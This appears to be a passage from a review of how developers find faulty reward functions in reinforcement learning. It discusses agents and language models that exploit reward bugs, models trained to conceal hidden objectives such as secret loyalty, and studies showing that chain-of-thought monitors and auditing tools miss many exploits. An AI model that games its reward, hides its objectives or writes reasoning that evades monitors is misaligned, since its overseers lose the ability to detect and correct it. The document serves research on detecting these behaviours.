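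A plausible explanation is that hedges add length. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. The penalty removed one way of earning undeserved reward but increased the incentive for another. Similarly, the Minecraft agent learned to stare at the sky after being penalized for looking at lava.

A developer who tested the new reward on a fixed set of responses could miss this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set can always tell a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. Whether the repair works depends on what the language model writes after training on the new reward, and those responses may be very different from the ones in the set. The Breakout agent probably had the same problem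 when it reached situations that did not appear in the expert's games.

They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases. Five made responses worse in at least one test, including Fein's, which improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the other. Twelve showed improved responses, but their papers didn't report enough about side effects. The papers on the other 13 included no measurement of whether responses improved. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a method with at least two language models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness, though such tests can only rule out the side effects they measure.

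### Looking for the flaw in the trained model

If nobody catches a flaw in the reward model, a language model may learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues (2025) built an exercise around this danger, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a language model that the organisers had trained to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

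The teams were looking for an objective in a trained model, but a developer with the reward model can edit a response and see how its score changes. A reward model doesn't learn to hide its biases, but a language model trained on it might. Both points give practical support to Michaud and colleagues' argument for examining the reward before training an agent on it.

The organisers of the exercise had planted the objective themselves, so they could tell whether a team had found it. Most searches for reward biases have no known answer to check against. Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a copy of the model and its training data so that others can test auditing methods in the same way.

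## Do explanations find reward bugs better than debugging without them?

Nobody has shown that developers find reward bugs better with explanations than without them. The teams working on the malware environment and the network simulator each discovered a reward bug after seeing an odd importance score, but neither gave the same problem to developers without the scores. A proper test would need a planted bug, like the hidden objective in the auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, and two groups of developers, one with explanations and one without. Rachum and colleagues propose a similar test and know of no earlier benchmark of this kind for reinforcement learning.

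The group without explanations should also have good debugging tools. A developer who distrusts a reward function can check it in several other ways, some much quicker than training a mask network.

### Reading, watching and comparing runs

Reading the reward code is the easiest check. It works best when a line is wrong, as in the malware environment. A missing line is harder to notice, such as the time penalty that the network simulator lacked, because a reader would have had to think of it unprompted. Learned rewards can't be checked this way because they have no formula to read.

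Watching a few episodes might have been enough to find the bug in the network simulator, where the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. Watching helps less when episodes are long or when a faulty agent behaves much like a correct one.

The developer can also write down two runs, one better than the other, and check that the reward function gives the better one a higher return. This doesn't require a trained agent. The malware reward would have failed this check, because a run that delays success can earn more than one that succeeds immediately. The developer wouldn't need any malware either, because a made-up list of detection scores is enough to calculate the rewards.

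Choosing which two runs to compare is difficult. In the network simulator, the bonus for taking over the whole network is so large that a run that earns it would almost certainly score higher than one that goes round in circles, so the reward function would pass that check despite both its faults. To catch the missing time penalty, the developer would have to compare two successful runs, one of them padded with failed attacks, and notice that they earn the same reward without discounting. A developer who thinks of that comparison has more or less found the bug already. Importance scores have an advantage here because the developer can compute them without suspecting a particular bug.

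Comparing runs also shows only which behaviour the reward function favours. It could miss rewards that are too close to zero to learn from, because these could still rank every pair of runs correctly.

### Warnings from the training run

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that monitors training and automatically prints a warning when something departs from the usual pattern. RLExplorer checks, for example, whether the agent keeps repeating an action, whether its choices become less random as it learns, and whether its rewards are still low near the end of training. The researchers tried it on 12 faults in programs posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It diagnosed 10 and added about 16% to the running time. One of the two it missed was a mistake in calculating the discounted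 reward, although it did warn that rewards were staying far below the maximum.

RLExplorer might have flagged the agents in both case studies, since both repeated their actions. But by default it warns only about more than ten identical actions, and the malware episodes lasted at most ten steps, so a developer would have had to lower the threshold. The warning might also have misled the developer, because RLExplorer treats repetition mainly as a sign that the agent is stuck on a mediocre solution and needs to explore more. More exploration did raise the evasion rate in the malware environment, so a developer who followed that advice would have seen an improvement and might have left the bug in place.

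Bouchoucha and colleagues also tested RLExplorer with 15 developers, who each spent 15 minutes looking for five planted faults by hand and then 10 minutes looking with the tool. They found 0.87 faults on average by hand and another 3.13 with the tool. But the developers always used the tool second, when they already knew the program, and no comparison group kept searching by hand for the extra 10 minutes. The researchers had also marked where the faults were in the code, and they put none of the faults in the reward function.

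Another kind of tool looks for agents that are already exploiting their reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test for such detectors. They trained a language model on scores from a second language model and added a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, so they knew the fault and could estimate when the model began to exploit it.

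The paper's own detector is an AI agent that sees only the task instructions, the answers and the overall scores. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is and then narrows down when it began to spread. It detected the exploit in all six test runs, and its best version was off from the estimated starting point by 20 training steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected the exploit in all six runs, but they were off by 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step on its own, missed the exploit in three of the six runs.

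All six runs contained an exploit, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also trained models in two other settings with the same kind of bonus, but those models never learned to exploit it. A detector would have had nothing to find there, even though the reward was just as faulty.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to recognise exploits in records of AI agents working at a command line. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the network caught 83% of the exploits. They estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as much as asking a large language model to judge each run. However, the network relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. It caught only 9% of the exploits after the researchers removed that text, and a version trained without the text caught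 23%.

Belenky and colleagues then deleted actions from a record one at a time and measured how the detector's score changed, much as brute force computes an importance score. In the version without written reasoning, the actions that revealed exploits included commands searching for the program that checks the agent's work. From these actions, a developer would know where to look for the loophole, which they could not learn from the detector's verdict alone. Detectors and explanations may therefore work better together than alone.

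### When people look for faults

Experiments show that a good explanation can help people find a fault, but few of the faults have been in a reward function. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) asked 60 non-experts in machine learning which of two agents had a fault. Both agents played Space Invaders about equally well, but one couldn't see its own ship.

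Participants watched a video of each agent and gave an answer, then studied 20 screenshots and answered again. Each screenshot appeared next to a different image of the game, in which the agent would have chosen another action. For half of the participants, a neural network had generated these images by changing the screenshot as little as possible. In this group, the share who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%. None of them correctly named the fault after the video, but 60% did after seeing these explanations.

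The other half saw the most similar real moment from the agent's earlier games. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, though this could be due to chance. The number of wrong answers stayed at nine, while the number of people who couldn't tell rose from two to seven, so the images seem to have made people less sure rather than confidently wrong. Some images differed from the screenshot in so many ways that it was hard to see which difference mattered.

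No group simply watched the videos again. But the second group spent its time in much the same way as the first and improved far less, so extra time and attention can't explain most of the first group's gain. However, the fault was in what the agent could see, and people who can spot that kind of fault may not be able to spot one in the reward.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, included a faulty reward. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river, jumping between logs. For one agent, the penalty for dying in the river was 10,000 instead of 200, while the reward for getting a frog home was only 5,000. In 2,000 test games, this agent never died in the river because it never tried to cross it. It stayed on the near side until a car hit it or it ran out of moves. The researchers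 had also started this agent with lower estimates of future reward, so the penalty may not have been the only cause.

The study used 11 methods to pick out clips of the agents, and each of the 77 participants watched the clips from six of the methods. Participants thought the timid agent needed practice everywhere, but its difficulty was getting onto the logs. The agent did so little that no method could pick out a clip that showed this.

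The study is weak evidence about explanations in general. No participants watched randomly chosen clips for comparison, and none had to work out the cause of the behaviour. The researchers also scored the answers about practice by where each agent had died. This agent never died in the river, so anyone who correctly chose the river would have been marked wrong.

A brute-force importance score might have done better. When the agent waits at the river's edge with no log in front of it, one of its three other moves is a fatal jump into the water. That jump alone would give the step a score of more than 3,000, while a step where the only danger was being hit by a car would score in the hundreds at most. A developer who saw that gap would have good reason to check the penalty for drowning.

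Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, tested a system called ASQ-IT, which lets people search for clips, such as those in which a car starts in lane 3 and ends in lane 4. The researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find this trigger. Eight could search for clips, while the other five could only browse 40 clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had ranked by importance.

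The students watched two videos of the fault and guessed the trigger, then used their system to test the guess. Of the eight who could search, six changed their answer and four of them improved it. The average score for all eight rose from 1.0 to 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3, and half had identified the exact trigger by the end. Only one of the five students with ranked clips changed their answer.

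Rachum and colleagues, one of whom helped develop ASQ-IT, point out that the students with ranked clips had made better first guesses. But both groups based those guesses on the same two videos, so the difference may reflect who was in each small group or what they had learned from an earlier practice task. Their weaker first guesses also left the students who could search with more room to improve.

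HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by importance, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing importance scores on a debugging task. Amitai and colleagues found that search worked better, but the fault was a switch between two policies, which a ranking by importance may not be suited to finding. In the StateMask study, people only said which explanation they preferred. None of these experiments asked people to find a faulty reward function using step-level scores.

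### Scoring an explanation by the repair

EvalXRL, a benchmark proposed by Rachum and colleagues, would come closer to testing this. They plan to break an agent in a known way and give an AI coding agent the source code, the broken agent's parameters and one explanation method. The coding agent could run the method repeatedly, form a theory, test it, retrain the broken agent and submit the result. The benchmark would then measure the retrained agent's performance in a copy of the environment that the coding agent can't change.

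If P stands for performance, the repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P_clean is the performance of an agent that never had the fault. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose the clean agent collects 20 on average and the broken one collects 4. A repair that brings the broken agent up to 16 scores 12/16, or 0.75.

The design includes two controls. In the first, the coding agent gets no explanation method and works only from the code and the environment. If it brings the broken agent up to 12, it scores 0.5, and the explanation in the example gets credit only for the remaining 0.25. In the second, the coding agent gets a plain description of the fault. The gap between its score and that of a perfect repair shows how much of the difficulty remains once it knows the cause.

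Four of the nine planned faults are in the reward function, and a fifth clips the rewards during training. The sealed copy is essential for these faults because a coding agent that could edit the reward that determines its score could get full marks by making every reward larger.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will worsen the repair of at least one fault. They expect this when an explanation points to something true that isn't the cause. For example, an explanation might correctly show that an agent stays near the small treasures because of their reward. The coding agent might then cut that reward, when the real fault is a discount factor of 0.3. A harmful repair would ordinarily score 0, the same as a useless one, so they plan to test this prediction without the score's lower limit of 0.

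Even if it succeeds, EvalXRL would only partly show whether explanations help find reward bugs. It scores repairs rather than diagnoses, so a coding agent could do well by replacing the whole reward function without finding the bug. Some bugs may also be too easy to find by reading the code. For instance, the bug that cuts the large treasure's reward changes just one number, and similar bugs may appear in a language model's training data. If the coding agent can repair nearly everything without explanations, no explanation method can show much benefit.

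Another limitation is that the methods to be tested include reward decomposition, feature-level explanations and HIGHLIGHTS, but not StateMask, RICE or AIRS, which include the methods that prompted the discoveries in the case studies. Rachum and colleagues have invited suggestions, so they could still add these methods. They had not yet run the pilot when they published the design.

### Accurate tools that don't help the investigator

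Similar comparisons exist for language models, but the target is a hidden behaviour rather than a reward bug. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made up to ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

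| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue a piece of plain text | about 35% |
| The same, with another model writing a variety of texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and reports from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool doesn't look inside the model. Tools that do raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations.

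Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately, yet they didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes couldn't separate useful clues from noise, and sometimes had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion.

The same could happen with importance scores. A method with high fidelity finds the steps that matter, but a developer may look at those steps and still not identify the bug.

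*Pando* (2026) compares tools that look inside a model with plain questioning on the same budget. If questioning alone could reveal the answer, a tool may seem to help when it has only led the investigator to ask better questions. The benchmark makes this comparison for models that explain their own behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all.

Plain questioning did at least as well as every tool when the models' explanations were truthful. When the explanations were false or missing, the best tools were based on gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output, but most of the others still failed to beat plain questioning. Rachum and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

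These results concern trained language models, so they apply to reward functions only by analogy. A developer can read short, well-documented reward code to see what it rewards, so importance scores may add little. Explanations probably help more when the code is long and tangled, or when the reward is a neural network.

### When the model writes down its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentioned what the reward favours, a developer could find a reward bug by reading it.

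In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal that it is exploiting a faulty reward. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a reward that favoured something other than what the instructions asked for. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. After training on the faulty rewards, the models exploited them in 87% of their answers on average. Another language model, which checked their reasoning for signs of exploitation, flagged only 18% of the exploits. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, even though the reasoning was mostly about keeping within the limit.

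This is probably because the models reason about what the prompt asks for, while the reward depends only on the answer. A model can learn to give answers that earn more reward without mentioning why. This could also be a problem for Belenky and colleagues' detector, which relies heavily on written reasoning. Its examples of exploits came from agents whose prompts told them to cheat, and those agents may have revealed more in their reasoning than an agent that learned to cheat during training would.

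Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative. They collected answers that had earned different rewards and asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They added each description to the prompt of a model that hadn't had this training, and kept one that helped it earn more reward. They then trained new models with that description in the prompt. These models mentioned the faulty reward in their reasoning much more often, and the monitor's average score rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

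For a developer, the description may be more useful than the reasoning. It explains the reward function itself, and nobody has to know the correct reward to produce it. Yan and Hewitt's method of choosing a description also tests its accuracy, because a badly wrong one is unlikely to help a model get more reward. A developer could compare the description with the task and notice, for instance, that the reward is higher for long answers when the instructions ask for short ones. Yan and Hewitt used the descriptions only for training, so it is still unclear whether the descriptions would help developers find bugs.
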